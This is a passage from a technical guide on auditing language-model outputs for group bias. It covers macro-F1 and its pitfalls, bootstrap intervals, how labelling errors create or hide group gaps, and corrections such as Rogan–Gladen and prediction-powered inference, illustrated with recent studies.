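| Married | 0.942 (190) | 0.944 (408) |
| Unmarried | 0.945 (109) | 0.947 (489) |

Comparing the same reviews before and after swapping the gender isolates its effect. Macro-F1 on the 429 reviews about men was 0.909 as written and 0.911 once they were about women. On the 395 reviews about women, it was 0.914 both ways. So the small gap between the two sets as written comes from some other difference between the reviews.

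The altered reviews for marital status include some with swapped genders, so the cells pair up less neatly. But each of 598 texts appears once with married terms and once with unmarried ones. Judging by the accuracy figures, Llama got 564 of the married versions right and 566 of the unmarried ones.

Laurence and colleagues found no significant differences and concluded that the model showed minimal bias. That seems right for this task, though comparing totals can miss changes that cancel out. If ten reviews went from right to wrong when "he" became "she", and eleven others went from wrong to right, the number of correct labels would change by only one. Counting the reviews whose label changed would be a more sensitive test. The result is also weak evidence of how a model would advise a married user, because marital status hardly matters to whether somebody had food poisoning.

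The researchers also compared reviews with standard and non-standard spelling, but they couldn't use the same texts for both groups. Accuracy was nearly identical, at 91.2% and 91.3%, but macro-F1 was 0.903 for standard spelling and 0.912 for non-standard. If reports of illness were more common in one group, the difference in base rates could have produced the macro-F1 gap even if Llama classified both groups equally well.

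### How certain a group's score is

In the worked example, the score of 0.79 for meat eaters comes from 200 sentences, of which only 20 are truly positive, and a different 200 would have given a different score. Auditors can use a *bootstrap* to estimate how much the score would vary. They draw 200 sentences at random from the original 200, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They calculate macro-F1 for the new set, repeat both steps about 2,000 times, and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

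For meat eaters, this range would be roughly 0.71 to 0.87, and for vegans roughly 0.86 to 0.94. With the same number of sentences, the range is about twice as wide when positive sentences are rare. For the gap between the groups, the range would be about 0.02 to 0.20. This range excludes zero, so an auditor would call the gap statistically significant, even though the classifier is equally good for both groups. The bootstrap only helps rule out an unlucky draw of sentences as the cause.

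Sentences from one answer also tend to resemble each other, and so do answers to one request. If an auditor treats 30 sentences from the same dinner plan as independent, the interval will be too narrow. Resampling whole requests, with all their answers, avoids this. In the small design, the auditor would resample 20 requests instead of 216,000 sentences, so the intervals may be wide.

*FAIIR* (Obadinma, Lachana and colleagues, 2024) shows how scores for small groups can be misleading. The paper presents a classifier that tags the problems young people raise in text conversations with Kids Help Phone, a Canadian crisis line. The classifier's F1 score was 0.65 for female users and 0.59 for trans female users, but the study had 5,955 conversations from female users, 32 from trans female users and 10 from First Nations users. If the scores of individual conversations had a standard deviation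 of 0.3, the 95% interval around 0.59 would run from about 0.49 to 0.69, so the true gap could be zero or more than twice the measured 0.06.

The table has no such intervals. The researchers instead tested whether the groups' scores differed from the overall score, got a p-value below 0.001, and concluded that there was no significant difference, although a p-value that low normally indicates one. A test on the groups' scores would also give the 10 First Nations conversations as much weight as the 5,955 from female users. The scores within each category are close together, which is mildly reassuring, but the test doesn't add to that.

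A table of models by groups also allows many comparisons. The Duolingo table has five per model (one for gender, three for age and one for diet), or 20 across the four models. A Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0025, which a gap based on few positive sentences will rarely meet. The "female" label, for example, has 124 positive sentences. If half of them are in the test portion, missing one more lowers recall by 1.6 points.

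### Similar scores, opposite errors

*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) tested whether models can recognise sexism in 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of the dialect labelled each comment, and the majority label was treated as correct. On the combined test set of 1,347 comments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored a macro-F1 of 0.799. AraBERT, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on the labelled comments, scored 0.771.

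Averaging scores over repeated runs gave a 95% interval of 0.003 to 0.053 for the difference, while first combining the runs into one decision per comment gave −0.003 to 0.052. Only the first interval excludes zero, so whether the difference counts as significant depends on how the runs are combined.

The models differed much more in their mistakes than in their scores. False positives made up 71% to 86% of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors across the test sets, compared with 42% to 58% for AraBERT and a similar model, MARBERT. GPT-5.6 Terra missed 3% to 11% of the comments that all three people had called sexist, while the smaller models missed 12% to 26%.

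One coder then sorted 245 of the errors by type. Of the 89 comments that only GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged, 35 were religious or modesty advice, such as a remark that the hijab is obligatory for Muslim women. Of the 73 sexist comments that only the smaller models missed, 20 prescribed roles for women, such as "the wife's duty is obedience and raising the children". A moderator who chose a model by macro-F1 alone wouldn't know whether to expect complaints from religious users or from women whose reports of abuse went unanswered.

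Two persona classifiers can have the same macro-F1 but flag different numbers of sentences. Suppose 100 of 200 sentences written for parents truly reflect the persona. A classifier with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 flags 115 of them. One with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 85. Both have a macro-F1 of 0.87, but an auditor using the first would report that 57.5% of the sentences reflect the persona, while an auditor using the second would report 42.5%.

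The study also shows how to test whether differences between the groups' sentences explain a gap. Most models did worst on Egyptian comments, which were also the least often sexist. Bazaid and Zubiaga grouped the comments by how many of the three people had called them sexist, and calculated each model's error rate at each level across all dialects. They then applied those rates to each dialect's mix of comments. This gives the gap that would appear if a model handled comparable comments equally well in every dialect.

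The expected gaps ranged from −0.027 to +0.009. The actual gap was −0.073 for GPT-5.6 Terra when its prompt included examples, and between −0.092 and −0.166 for four language models built for Arabic. The mix of comments therefore explains little of the actual gaps. The models may be worse at Egyptian Arabic, the Egyptian comments may be harder, or the Egyptian labellers may have applied a different standard. The study can't separate these explanations because each dialect had its own three labellers.

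An auditor can run a simpler version of this check with a classifier's overall sensitivity and specificity. For the vegans and meat eaters, it would predict the whole 11-point gap.

### What to report with macro-F1

*Balanced accuracy*, also called macro recall, is the average of sensitivity and specificity. It is 0.90 for both vegans and meat eaters in the worked example, and Opitz shows that it doesn't change when only the base rate does. But it doesn't show what share of the classifier's flags are wrong. Half of the flags for meat eaters were wrong, which matters a great deal to anyone who reads the flagged sentences as examples. Balanced accuracy also can't distinguish a classifier that flags too much from one that flags too little.

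| What the auditor reports | Changes with the base rate alone | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | Yes | Which kind of error is more common |
| Balanced accuracy | No | Which kind of error is more common, and how many flagged sentences are wrong |
| Sensitivity and specificity | No | How many flagged sentences are wrong |
| All four counts | Yes | Nothing that the other measures show, but many groups are hard to compare |

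The choice of metric can change which system wins. Opitz reanalysed a 2017 competition to classify tweets as positive, negative or neutral, in which the organisers ranked 37 systems by balanced accuracy. The fifth-placed system had the highest accuracy of the top eight, and its recall varied much less across the three classes, from 64% to 70%, compared with 51% to 88% for one of the two joint winners.

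Sensitivity and specificity are the most useful pair for comparing groups, because they show the direction of the errors and an auditor can calculate the other measures from them and the base rate. Precision is sensitivity × b / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b)), where b is the base rate. With both rates at 0.9, precision is 0.90 at a base rate of 50% and 0.32 at 5%. Applying this formula to new text only works if sensitivity and specificity stay the same there. Printing the four counts for each group takes little space and lets readers calculate whichever measure they prefer.

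Macro-F1 is still a sound way to choose between classifiers that have labelled the same sentences, especially when one class is rare. A classifier that never flagged anything would label about 90% of the sentences for meat eaters correctly, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.47. Opitz adds that macro-F1 favours classifiers that do well on every class and also flag about the right number of items, which helps if the test sentences resemble the ones the classifier will meet in use. Macro-F1 can also compare groups fairly if the texts are the same apart from the attribute, as in the restaurant reviews, or if the auditor has weighted the classes equally in every group. All of this assumes that the reference labels are accurate, and equally accurate for every group.

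## How labelling errors create, hide or reverse group gaps

Labelling errors can enter an audit in two places. When auditors score a classifier against people's labels, those labels may be wrong, so some of the classifier's correct answers are marked as errors. When auditors use a classifier's labels as data, for example to count the sentences that reflect a persona, the classifier's mistakes end up in the count. In both cases, the main danger is *differential error*, where the rate of labelling errors differs between the groups being compared.

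### Wrong reference labels

Suppose a classifier labels 95% of group A's sentences correctly and 98% of group B's, and half the sentences in each group are truly positive. The reference labels for A are all correct, but a random 10% of those for B are wrong.

Out of 1,000 of B's sentences, the classifier gets 980 right and 20 wrong. About 98 of the 980 have a wrong reference label, so they count as mistakes. About two of the 20 also have a wrong reference label. Because there are only two labels, the classifier's answer matches the wrong one and counts as correct. The measured accuracy is (980 − 98 + 2) / 1,000, or 88.4%. Macro-F1 is also 88.4% if the classifier's errors are equally common in both classes. The classifier is three points better on B, but the auditor would report that it is almost seven points worse.

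If *a* is the true accuracy and *e* is the share of wrong reference labels, the measured accuracy is a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e. Labelling errors can easily hide a small gap. For example, if the true accuracy is 95% for group A and 98% for group B, both groups would score 95% if only 3.1% of B's labels were wrong and all of A's were right. If 10% of the labels were wrong in both groups, A would score 86.0% and B 88.4%, so the order would be right but the gap would shrink from 3 percentage points to 2.4.

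The formula assumes that the labellers and the classifier make unrelated mistakes. If they make the same ones, wrong labels raise the score. A classifier that is right 90% of the time would score 100% if the labellers had made exactly the same mistakes, such as taking "Ready in 20 minutes" as a sign of a parent. The classifier could then score highest on the group that it and the labellers share the most stereotypes about.

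Wrong labels can also make unequal performance look equal. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2021) gives an example in which a classifier finds 100 of the 200 truly positive items in one group and 200 of the 300 in the other, so its sensitivity is 50% and 67%. The first group's labels are all correct, but a quarter of the second group's are wrong, and only 225 of the 300 items labelled positive there really are. The classifier finds 150 of those 225 and correctly rejects the other 75 items, but each rejection counts as a miss. Its measured sensitivity in the second group is therefore 150 out of 300, or 50%, the same as in the first.

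### Small groups

An error rate of 10% is not unusual. Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, cite an analysis that found wrong labels on 30% of 1,000 examples from a Google dataset of emotions in text. They tested how such errors affect the results for large and small groups. Using fixed models trained on census, credit and online-comment data, they flipped up to 30% of the test labels at random and measured how much each group's results changed.

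Their main measure was calibration error, the mismatch between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right. In every dataset, calibration error changed by a larger percentage for the smallest group than for the largest. When the task was to predict income, flipping 10% of the labels changed calibration error by at least 20%. They report the same pattern for false positive rates, false negative rates and overall error.

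Adebayo and colleagues explain that flipping even a few labels can have a dramatic effect in a small group. This is partly because the share of wrong labels varies more by chance in small groups. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, accuracy falls by the same amount on average in a group of 100 as in a group of 10,000. But the actual share of wrong labels typically varies by about three percentage points either way in the smaller group and by only 0.3 in the larger one. A percentage change also looks bigger when the starting value is small. The researchers measured each group separately, so their results don't show how often label errors would reverse a gap.

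They also flipped labels in the training data, which matters to auditors who train their own persona classifier. Wrong labels on 5% of the training examples could noticeably change a model's results for the smallest groups. In a separate test on images, training methods designed to cope with wrong labels protected the larger group's results until about a quarter of the labels were wrong, but the smaller group's results were sensitive even to low error rates.

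### When a gap could change sign

Auditors seldom know how many of their labels are wrong, but they can work out how many would have to be wrong to overturn a result. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) does this for tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The labels record whether police arrested the person again. If police are less likely to arrest White people for the same offence, White reoffenders are more likely to be labelled "did not reoffend".

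To keep the analysis simple, the researchers assumed that the labels were accurate for Black defendants and that the only errors for White defendants were missed offences. They calculated the best and worst results consistent with a given number of missed offences, without assuming anything about who had committed them. They also showed how to drop the assumption about Black defendants.

One tool, built from Pennsylvania sentencing records, seemed to overestimate the risk that White offenders would be arrested again. If 1,001 of the 31,607 White offenders had reoffended without being caught, the tool could have been equally well calibrated for both groups. Those 1,001 would be 6.9% of all White reoffenders, caught or not. If more than about 13% of White offenders had reoffended without being caught, the tool could have been underestimating their risk instead.

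Label errors can also make a gap look smaller than it is. COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants and a higher false negative rate for White ones. Some defenders of the tool attributed these gaps to a difference in reoffending rates. Fogliato and colleagues assumed that 12% of White defendants had reoffended without being arrested, which would make the two groups' reoffending rates equal. Under most assumptions about which defendants these were, the true gaps would be larger than the measured ones.

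The same method works for a persona classifier. In the earlier example about parents, the classifier flagged 11 of the 20 sentences that labellers marked as reflecting the persona, a sensitivity of 55%, and 12 of the other 80. If the labellers missed eight sentences like "Choose the hotel with the fenced pool", the classifier's true sensitivity would be 19 out of 28, or 68%, if it flagged all eight, and 11 out of 28, or 39%, if it flagged none. So if its sensitivity for vegans were 60%, the auditor couldn't tell whether it was more sensitive for parents or for vegans.

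These ranges include unlikely cases, because labellers would rarely miss exactly the sentences that the classifier flags. Narrowing the ranges requires knowing which sentences labellers tend to miss.

### An automatic scorer that makes mistakes

More often, auditors count the classifier's flags to estimate what share of a model's sentences reflect the persona. The result is

measured rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

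where *p* is the true rate.

Suppose each group has 1,000 sentences, 200 of which reflect the persona. The classifier's sensitivity is 0.9 for both groups, so it correctly flags 180 sentences in each. Its specificity is 0.95 for group A but only 0.80 for group B, perhaps because B's answers contain more phrases that it wrongly associates with the persona. It therefore also flags 40 of A's 800 negative sentences and 160 of B's. The measured rates are 22% and 34%, so the classifier's errors have created a 12-point gap. Checking the classifier on both groups combined would show 88% accuracy but not the difference in specificity.

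With other true rates, the same classifier can hide or reverse a gap.

| True rate, A | True rate, B | Measured rate, A | Measured rate, B | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 22.0% | 34.0% | The errors create one |
| 34% | 20% | 33.9% | 34.0% | A 14-point gap almost disappears |
| 30% | 20% | 30.5% | 34.0% | A 10-point gap reverses |

False positives cause most of the error, because most sentences are negative. If both specificities were 0.95 and the sensitivities were 0.9 and 0.75, again a difference of 0.15, the measured rates would be 22% and 19%.

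Equal error rates are much less harmful, but they usually shrink a real gap. Subtracting one group's measured rate from the other's gives

measured gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap

when both groups have the same sensitivity and specificity. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, the multiplier is 0.7. If the true rates are 40% and 20%, the measured ones are 48% and 34%, so both rates are too high while the gap falls from 20 points to 14. The earlier classifier for vegans and meat eaters, with 0.9 for both measures, would turn true rates of 50% and 10% into 50% and 18%. As long as the classifier is better than chance, equal error rates can't create a gap or reverse one, apart from random variation.

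### A high F1 and a misleading comparison

How far scoring errors move a comparison in practice is the subject of Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*. The paper calculates a signed error for each group:

signed error = (1 − specificity) × (1 − p) − (1 − sensitivity) × p

A group's signed error is the share of its answers that are false positives, which raise the measured rate, minus the share that are false negatives, which lower it. The measured gap differs from the true gap by the difference between the two groups' signed errors. In the example where both groups have a true rate of 20%, A's signed error is two points and B's is 14, so labelling errors account for the whole 12-point gap. Crayton notes that epidemiologists described the same error structure as early as 1954, but researchers who compare language models' answers rarely check for it.

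The case study asked six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, 180 questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist. Follow-up prompts pressed the models in different ways, such as asking them to reconsider or insisting that the invented thing was real. An automatic scorer decided whether each answer made an unsupported claim, using rules for clear answers and a language model for ambiguous ones. Another language model, Mistral Large 3, provided the reference labels.

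On a balanced sample of 288 answers, the scorer's F1 was 0.916, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% (1 of 38) under one type of prompt to 33.3% (7 of 21) under another. These counts are small, and a test across all six types of prompt could not rule out that the true rates were equal (p = 0.11).

A second check provides stronger evidence because it used the same cases throughout. Crayton collected answers to four follow-up prompts for each of 300 model-question pairs and had both the scorer and Mistral label every answer.

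| Comparison of follow-up prompts | Gap from the automatic scorer | Gap from the reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing confidence in the model's knowledge, against asking it to reconsider | 9.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Also insisting that the thing exists, against asking it to reconsider | 11.3 points | 7.0 points |
| Also insisting that the thing exists, against telling the model to assume so | −16.3 points | −16.7 points |

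In the first comparison, the scorer overstated the gap by 7.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8), and the remaining 2.3 points could easily be due to chance. None of the three gaps reversed, and the last hardly changed. A scorer can therefore be adequate for one comparison and misleading for another in the same study.

The groups in this study are types of prompt, not types of user, but the arithmetic is the same. Putting "I'm 68" before a question can change the wording of the answer, and a scorer may judge one kind of wording less accurately. The study can't show how large the effect would be for age or diet. Its reference labels also come from a language model, so the 2.3-point figure may be wrong. Labels from MiniMax M3, a third company's model, gave the same figure for the same answers, but the two models could make the same mistakes, and Crayton had no human labels to check them against.

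### Identical sentences about different groups

The closest evidence of differential error involving gender comes from Wang and Song (2026), *Same Sentence, Different Construct*. They filled each of 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a test of hate speech classifiers, with seven groups in turn, including women, Muslims, immigrants and disabled people. As with the altered restaurant reviews, the rest of the wording stayed the same.

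Four current language models labelled the sentences, and all had a balanced accuracy above 0.95 on the full test. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other groups. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 points for GLM-5.3-Flash. MiniMax M3.1 Flash missed only two of the statements about women.

The models also had to explain each label. They often described a statement about women as personal dislike or as aimed at one individual, but usually cited the group's protected status when the same words were about another group. Hy4's explanations differed in this way in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the version about women. The explanations may not reveal how the model reached its labels, but they suggest that it applied a narrower definition of hate to statements about women. Adding a definition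 that explicitly included sex didn't close the gap.

An extra miss rate of 8.3 points has a modest effect when hate is rare. If 20% of the statements about each group were hateful, it would lower the measured rate for women by about 1.7 points, which could produce a small gap but wouldn't explain a large one. The women here are the targets of the statements, not the users, and a persona classifier detects something different. Still, anyone who uses a language model to detect condescension towards women should check whether it detects the same condescension towards men equally often.

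Differential error doesn't always appear. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared a language model's labels with those of people from different demographic groups and found no significant difference in error rates in any of 21 tests after correcting for multiple comparisons. The largest gap was in the paper's third dataset, where the model disagreed with 38% of the labels from Black raters and 23% to 30% of those from other ethnic groups.

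### Where wrong labels come from

Many wrong labels come from simple rules. In *Listening between the Lines*, Tigunova, Yates and colleagues (2019) tried to predict people's age, gender, profession and family status from what they write. They labelled Reddit users by searching for phrases such as "I am" followed by a number and "years old". They warn that this can misread "I am 10 years old boy's mother" as giving the writer's own age, and "I am a single child" as giving their family status. People checked the test set of about 400 users per attribute for such mistakes, but not the much larger training set.

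The error about the mother is differential, because people without children have less reason to mention a ten-year-old's age, and it puts her in the wrong group. Audits that use scripted prompts avoid this mislabelling because the auditor chooses the user's attribute, but audits of real conversations don't. If 10% of the users labelled as parents have no children, and 10% of those labelled as childless are parents, each group's average moves towards the other's and the measured gap shrinks by a fifth.

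A label can also go out of date, as Ellen DeGeneres's did when she stopped being vegan. She is the only persona that Tang and colleagues list under veganism in WikiPersonas, so the label is wrong for the whole vegan group. The raters who judged which answers she would prefer were unlikely to catch the error, because they first had to pass a quiz that described her as vegan "at least at one point in her life", and their instructions said that a vegan would reject a dinner with meat.

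People's stereotypes are harder to spot than outdated facts. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) analyses how people judge what another group would think. An older person guessing how Generation Z sees the word "slay" may rely on the few young people they know. The paper argues that a rater's background affects both whom they picture and how they interpret what those people would think, and that these two errors tend to bias the judgement in the same direction. A childless labeller might similarly picture one harried friend when deciding whether a sentence suits a parent. Adding labellers helps only if they don't all picture the same kind of person.

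### Missing labels

Missing labels can create a false gap even if every label given is correct. Suppose the answers to 28-year-olds and the answers to 68-year-olds each contain 100 sentences, 20 of them patronising. If the judge declines to label 10 of the patronising sentences for the older users and labels everything else correctly, the measured rate is 20% for the younger users and 11% (10 of 90) for the older users. The older users seem to be treated better because half of the patronising sentences in their answers were not counted.

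Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, measured this effect by having language models and older tools guess the race of 19,998 North Carolina voters from their names, then comparing the guesses with the race the voters had stated. When Claude Haiku 4.5 gave one of the test's four racial categories, it was right 89.3% of the time, more often than any other tool. But it gave one for only about half the voters, and refused or answered "Unknown" for most of the rest. An older tool, pyethnicity, did slightly better on the voters that both labelled, at 90.0%.

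The researchers then used the guessed labels to compare White and Black voters.

| | White voters | Black voters | True gap | Gap using Haiku's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 54.4 | 50.1 | 4.3 years | 10.3 years |
| Registered as Democrats | 20.4% | 73.3% | 52.9 points | 33.8 points |

The same labels more than doubled one gap and shrank the other by over a third. Haiku's failure to label some voters accounted for 4.4 of the 6.0 extra years in the age gap. The Black voters it labelled "Unknown" were 55.0 years old on average, so leaving them out made Black voters as a group look too young. When the researchers used pyethnicity to fill in the missing labels, the error in the age gap almost disappeared.

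The registration gap shrank mainly because wrong labels mixed White and Black voters together. When the researchers treated each tool's best guess as the truth, every tool understated the gap, by between 36% (Haiku) and 65%. Using pyethnicity to fill in Haiku's missing labels made this error larger, because pyethnicity often mislabelled those harder names. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses a similar trade-off for decision-makers who learn outcomes only for the people they accept. Measuring fairness on those people alone is misleading, but predicting the missing outcomes adds the predictor's errors.

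The voter study labels people by race, whereas most persona classifiers label the answers, but the lesson about missing cases applies to both. If a judge can answer "can't tell", the auditor should count those responses separately for each group and read some of the sentences that received them.

### Errors and honest disagreement

Two labels can differ without either being wrong. Tigunova and colleagues also asked people to label the professions of film characters, and the labellers agreed moderately (kappa 0.47), partly because some characters have two professions. Batman is both a superhero and a businessman, so two labellers could choose differently and both be right. By contrast, anyone who understood the sentence about the ten-year-old boy would see that the rule mislabelled his mother.

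A practical test is to show labellers the relevant facts and the written rule, then ask them to reconsider. Someone who hadn't heard that DeGeneres stopped being vegan would probably change the label. Two people who disagree about whether "Is this pizza vegetarian?" suggests a vegetarian speaker may still disagree, which would mean the problem is with the rule.

Wang and Song found both kinds of problem in the same test. All four models gave the "wrong" label to the same item 9.5 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. Many of these items were abuse aimed at an individual, which the models labelled as hate and HateCheck did not. Checking the labels more carefully wouldn't remove this disagreement about what hate speech means. The missed statements about women were errors by the models' own standard as well as HateCheck's, because the models that missed them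 usually labelled the same words hateful when they were about another group.

Disagreement between labellers can also decide whether there is a gap. An audit might compare 100 sentences written for mothers with 100 written for fathers. The labellers agree that 10 in each set reflect the user's parenthood, because they mention the children. They are split on whether quick recipe recommendations count, which make up another 15 sentences for mothers and five for fathers. The rate is 10% for both groups if the recipes don't count, but 25% for mothers and 15% for fathers if they do. Each result is correct under its own definition, so the auditor should report both. Dropping the disputed sentences would leave 10 out of 85 for mothers and 10 out of 95 for fathers, or 11.8% and 10.5%, a gap that neither definition produces.

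## Checking labels and correcting the estimate

An auditor can measure how often a classifier errs for each group by having people carefully label some of the sentences it classified. The auditor can then use those error rates to estimate the true count from the classifier's count, but only if people check the right sentences.

### A procedure for checking labels

In the small design, each value of an attribute, such as "vegan" or "68", has about 18,000 sentences. An auditor could check them like this:

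1. Write the rule for a positive label and finish adjusting the classifier on other sentences. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns that even informal changes made after looking at mistakes on the checked sentences make the classifier's error look too small.
2. For each value, draw ten sentences at random from the answers to each of the 20 requests, which gives 200.
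3. Hide the classifier's labels and, where the question allows it, the user attribute. Somebody judging whether a sentence is patronising doesn't need to know that the user is 68, and might find more condescension if they did. For diet, the auditor can ask what the sentence implies about the user's diet, which people can answer without knowing it.
4. Have two people label each sentence without seeing each other's answers.
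5. Let them discuss their disagreements, and have a third person decide any that remain. Keep the original labels, because frequent disputes in one group suggest that its labels are less reliable. If a dispute exposes a hole in the rule, fix the rule and apply it to every sentence.
6. For each group, report the four counts, sensitivity and specificity with their intervals, and the number of disputes.

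For all nine values, this means labelling 1,800 sentences twice, which takes ten hours at ten seconds per label. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition and treats 15 as the minimum. Those label counts are enough for the statistics to work properly but too few to detect a small gap.

### Why rechecking only the apparent mistakes misleads

To save time, an auditor might recheck only the sentences where the classifier and the reference label disagree. With yes-or-no labels, this can only raise the classifier's score, because each changed label turns an apparent mistake into a correct answer. Sentences where the classifier and the labeller made the same mistake aren't rechecked, so they still count as correct.

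Suppose a classifier labels 90% of sentences correctly for both vegans and parents, with 1,000 sentences for each group. In both groups, 10% of the reference labels are wrong, and these errors are unrelated to the classifier's. The measured accuracy is 82% for both. If the auditor rechecks only the 180 disagreements for parents, 90 turn out to be labelling mistakes, and accuracy for parents rises to 91%. Accuracy for vegans stays at 82%, so the recheck has created a nine-point gap. Rechecking the disagreements in both groups would give 91% for both. This is one point too high, and the error would be larger if the classifier and the labellers tended to make the same mistakes.

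A better approach is to recheck the disagreements in both groups and a random 100 of each group's 820 agreements. Each mistake found among those 100 represents about eight among the 820.

Medical researchers call a related problem verification bias. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* describes two studies of how well police officers recognise drug use. Both studies gave toxicology tests only to people the officers had judged to be on drugs, so they couldn't identify drug users the officers had missed. By contrast, *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for infected joints, investigated the disagreements but didn't use the findings to recalculate the test's accuracy.

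Choosing difficult sentences causes a similar problem. Crayton checked the scorer on both the balanced sample and one with many difficult answers. For the prompt asking models to reconsider, 96% of the scorer's flags were correct in the balanced sample and 67% in the difficult one. Both figures come from few flags. Still, difficult cases are better for showing how a classifier fails than for estimating how often it fails.

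### Working back to the true rate

The measured rate is sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the true rate. Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives

measured rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × *p*

The first term is the share of sentences the classifier would flag even if none of them reflected the persona. Subtracting it from both sides and dividing by the multiplier of *p* gives

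*p* = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the earlier example, the classifier flagged 22% of group A's sentences and 34% of group B's. Its sensitivity was 0.9 for both groups, but its specificity was 0.95 for A and 0.80 for B.

- Group A: (0.22 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.17 / 0.85 = 20%
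- Group B: (0.34 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.14 / 0.70 = 20%

The 12-point gap disappears, as it should. But if the auditor had checked the classifier on both groups together and used the overall specificity of 0.875, the corrected rates would be 12.3% and 27.7%, and the false gap would grow to more than 15 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows this happening with real data. Two language models judged Gemma 3's and Qwen 2.5's answers to biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judges' raw grades put it 12.7 or 11.5 points behind, depending on the judge. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 or 22 points. The judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, so one set of error rates couldn't fit both. Fiedler compared models rather than groups of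 users, but the correction formula is the same.

Measuring the error rates separately removed most of this bias, but the 95% intervals were at least about 100 points wide. For Gemma's answers, sensitivity + specificity − 1 was only 0.09 for one judge and 0.18 for the other. The correction divides by this number, so a value this small magnifies any error in the measured rates.

### How many human labels the correction needs

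An interval for the corrected rate has to include the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity as well as in the measured rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance as

[*m*(1 − *m*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/*n*₀ + *p*² × Se(1 − Se)/*n*₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here *m* is the measured rate among the *n* sentences that only the classifier labelled, and Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity. People checked *n*₀ truly negative and *n*₁ truly positive sentences. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus about 1.96 times the square root of the variance. Lee and colleagues also adjust the counts slightly so that the interval works better with few labels.

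In simulations with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and 200 human labels, the method's intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. Intervals based on the judge's raw rate almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate.

In one example with the same sensitivity and specificity, they find that about 200 human labels are enough for an interval less than ten percentage points wide. This example is favourable because the measured rate is 30%, the rate the classifier would flag if the true rate were zero, so the method cuts off the half of the interval that falls below zero. With a measured rate of 50%, the same 200 labels give an interval about 21 points wide.

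An auditor could also ignore the classifier and use the people's labels alone. Lee and colleagues calculated that, if sensitivity and specificity are equal and the classifier has labelled an unlimited number of sentences, the correction is more precise than this only when both are above about 0.85. Even at 0.9, it is more precise only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, was accurate enough to make the correction more precise, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark. In many persona audits, the people's labels alone would probably be more precise too, because few sentences reflect the user's attribute.

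### Starting from the people's labels

*Prediction-powered inference* uses the same data without estimating sensitivity or specificity. For group B, it could work like this:

1. The classifier labels 1,000 sentences and flags 34%.
2. People label another 200 random sentences from the group and mark 19% as positive.
3. The classifier labels the same 200 and flags 33%, which is 14 points too many.
4. The auditor subtracts those 14 points from 34% and gets 20%.

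A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the classifier affects the estimate. It starts with the people's 19% and adds a weight times the difference between the classifier's two rates, 34% and 33%. A weight of 1 gives 20% again, and a weight of 0 leaves the estimate at 19%. PPI++ uses the weight that makes the estimate most precise, so a poor classifier gets little weight. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples.

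The table shows how far the 95% interval would extend on either side of the estimate for the two groups in the example. It assumes that people label 200 random sentences per group and the classifier labels another 1,000.

| Method | Group A | Group B | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's labels only | 5.5 points | 5.5 points | 7.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 4.9 points | 8.7 points | 9.9 points |
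| PPI++ with the best weight | 3.7 points | 4.7 points | 5.9 points |

For estimating the gap, Rogan–Gladen is worse than discarding the classifier's labels. But as Lee and colleagues point out, it still works when the checked sentences have a different base rate from the rest, provided that the classifier's sensitivity and specificity are the same. Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample of the sentences it is correcting. An auditor who follows the procedure above has one for every group, so PPI++ is usually the better choice. It can still overestimate the gap, though. In Fiedler's biology example, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8.

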